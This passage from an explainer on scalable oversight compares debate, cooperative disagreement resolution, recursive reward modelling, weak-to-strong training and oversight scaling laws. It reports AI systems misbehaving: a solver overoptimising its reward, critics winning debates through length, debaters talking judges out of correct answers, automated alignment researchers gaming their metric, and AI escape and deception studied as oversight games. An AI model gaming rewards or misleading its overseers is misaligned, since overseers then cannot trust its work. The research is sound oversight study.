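| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, and so was Gemma's decline. In further tests, Carro and colleagues gave the AI judges a true or false belief about the topic beforehand. Debate then significantly helped two of the five commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

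The human result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The percentages imply that there were only about 90 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single adviser instead, but the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. Confidence was somewhat informative, since the most confident 28% of judgements by people who had read a debate were right 75% of the time.

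Debate can also serve as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (August 2026) trained one model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. They sampled the judge eight times. For example, if it accepted a solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

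Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, which is overoptimisation. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers. The stability is more useful than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

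This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the critic from winning this way, but sometimes left it too little room to explain a real fault. With an even weaker judge, training was more robust when the solver could reply in an extra round. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training, even though they did not improve single verdicts in the May study.

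### Cooperation instead of argument

Two models that disagree can also try to resolve their disagreement together. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues asked pairs of AI advisers to find the exact point on which they differed, examine the evidence and change their answers if persuaded. A weaker model then gave the final answer. The test used 620 expert-level questions on which the advisers had initially disagreed.

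The judges were right 19.6% of the time on their own, 57.0% after reading independent advice from both advisers, 62.1% after cooperation, and 49.2% after debate. Since one of the two advisers' answers was right, picking one at random would have scored 50%, so these debates did not help the judges choose.

In a comparison using one pair of advisers, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two groups of stronger judges. The weakest judges probably benefited because they had little left to judge under cooperation. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. Always taking the better adviser's first answer would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the whole procedure, but nobody would know in advance which adviser was better.

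Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers reason honestly. If both agreed that rule 212 was safe, the manager would almost certainly approve it. Cooperation can make good advice easier to use, but it offers little protection when the advisers agree on bad advice.

### Why debate helps in some studies and not in others

How well debate works depends a lot on what the judge can see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. They were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after consulting one person. One debater could supply evidence the judge lacked, and the other could point out what that evidence left out. With the AI systems of the time, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after consulting one AI.

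The people in the October experiment also lacked facts that the debaters could supply. Most of the AI judges already knew those facts, so they had less to gain from debate, and the debaters could talk them out of correct answers. In the May experiment, the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so a critic could help only by improving the judge's check of that answer.

How easily a judge can use an argument also depends on the task. A critic of a program can give an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through that one case. A weak judge may be unable to check any part of an argument about graduate-level chemistry. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind, though their experiments did not vary the gap directly.

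### Judging the parts

Recursive reward modelling splits a hard judgement into easier ones. In the robot example, people might first train one helper to list every movement the program allows, another to measure how close each movement comes to a hazard, and a third to draw the path on a floor plan. People can judge each output and fit a reward model to their judgements. The manager then uses the helpers to judge whole programs, and these judgements train the model that writes the programs. The method is recursive because that model can become a helper on a still harder task. It assumes that the judgement divides into parts people can assess, and that the helpers' mistakes don't build up.

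Evidence is mixed on whether a judgement can be divided among several people. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

False alarms also add up over many small checks, as they did with Beno's 23 rules for coding agents. If the manager checks all 300 movement rules and wrongly fails a safe one 1% of the time, a safe program has a 5% chance of passing every check (0.99³⁰⁰). A critic that identifies the dangerous rule spares the manager most of these checks, but the manager then depends on the critic to find it.

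### A strong student with a weak teacher

Weak-to-strong training gives the judge no help. The manager, or a small model standing in for them, labels thousands of programs as safe or dangerous and gets many wrong. Developers then train a much stronger model on these labels. They hope that the stronger model already has a good concept of danger and that the labels will teach it to apply that concept instead of copying the mistakes.

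Training a student on labels from a weaker supervisor can work if the supervisor's mistakes are irregular. But if a manager who labels programs never recognises the danger of reversing near stairs, every program that does so will be labelled "safe", and the student can learn that false rule as easily as a correct one. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students trained with earlier methods often surpassed their teachers but did not reach the level of students trained on correct labels. The paper's method keeps only the weak labels that seem trustworthy, which nearly closed the gap on knowledge questions, mathematics and chess puzzles.

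Researchers often report how much of the gap between a weak teacher and training on correct labels a method recovers, where 0 means no better than the weak teacher and 1 means as good as training on correct labels. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week on four promising methods and recovered 0.23 with a small pair of models. Copies of Claude working as researchers then reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production, and Anthropic acknowledges that the automated researchers gamed the measure in unexpected ways. Calculating the measure also requires correct answers, which developers lack when nobody can judge the work.

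### As the overseer falls further behind

All these methods become harder as the model under supervision pulls ahead. In April 2025, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how fast success declines. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent, and rated both on the scale used for chess players, which is another form of the Bradley–Terry formula:

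P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the overseer's skill at the particular game and H is the opponent's. An overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. Skill at the game can rise faster or slower than general ability, so the researchers measured both.

| Game | Estimated success when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
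| Finding the hidden opponent in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a flaw deliberately hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate does best partly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimates extrapolate from the models of the time, which were only pretending to deceive, so they are a poor forecast for today's systems. But they do show that success in one kind of oversight is weak evidence of success in another.

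The estimates also allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, and skill rises point for point with general ability. Against an opponent 400 points more able, the overseer wins half the time. Adding one intermediate model halfway between them creates two steps, each of which succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the overall success rate falls to 52%, because every step must succeed. If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, adding steps generally doesn't help.

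### The human time each method needs

Better judgements can take much longer. At 240 words a minute, a 150-word critique takes about 40 seconds to read and a 600-word debate takes two and a half minutes. The table shows the reading time for 5,000 judgements, about as many as Christiano and colleagues collected for an Atari game. It excludes time for thinking or checking.

| What the person does each time | Time per judgement | Time for 5,000 |
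|---|---|---|
| Compares two short clips | 4 seconds | 6 hours |
| Reads one critique | 40 seconds | 56 hours |
| Reads a short debate | 2.5 minutes | 208 hours |
| Follows a one-hour debate | 1 hour | 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work |

An hour-long debate might help a manager approve one important program, but it can't supply labels for everyday training. Recursive reward modelling needs a set of human judgements for every helper, although people can reuse the helpers. Weak-to-strong training needs the least human time per answer because the student learns from labels that people or a small model have already made.

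Several people could judge each debate, but this takes a lot of time. If each judge is independently right 57.6% of the time, a majority vote needs about 115 judges to be right 95% of the time, and they would spend nearly five hours in total reading the debate. Judges' errors are also probably not fully independent, since some false statements will fool most readers. In the October experiment, small groups of people who voted according to their confidence reached 65.3% accuracy, and discussing the debate first did not improve it.

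People could instead judge a small random sample and leave the rest to an AI judge, as they do when correcting machine labels, but this helps only if their verdicts are more accurate than the AI's. In the October experiment, the commercial AI judges in the table were right at least 79% of the time after reading a debate, so corrections from people who were right 57.6% of the time would have made their labels worse.
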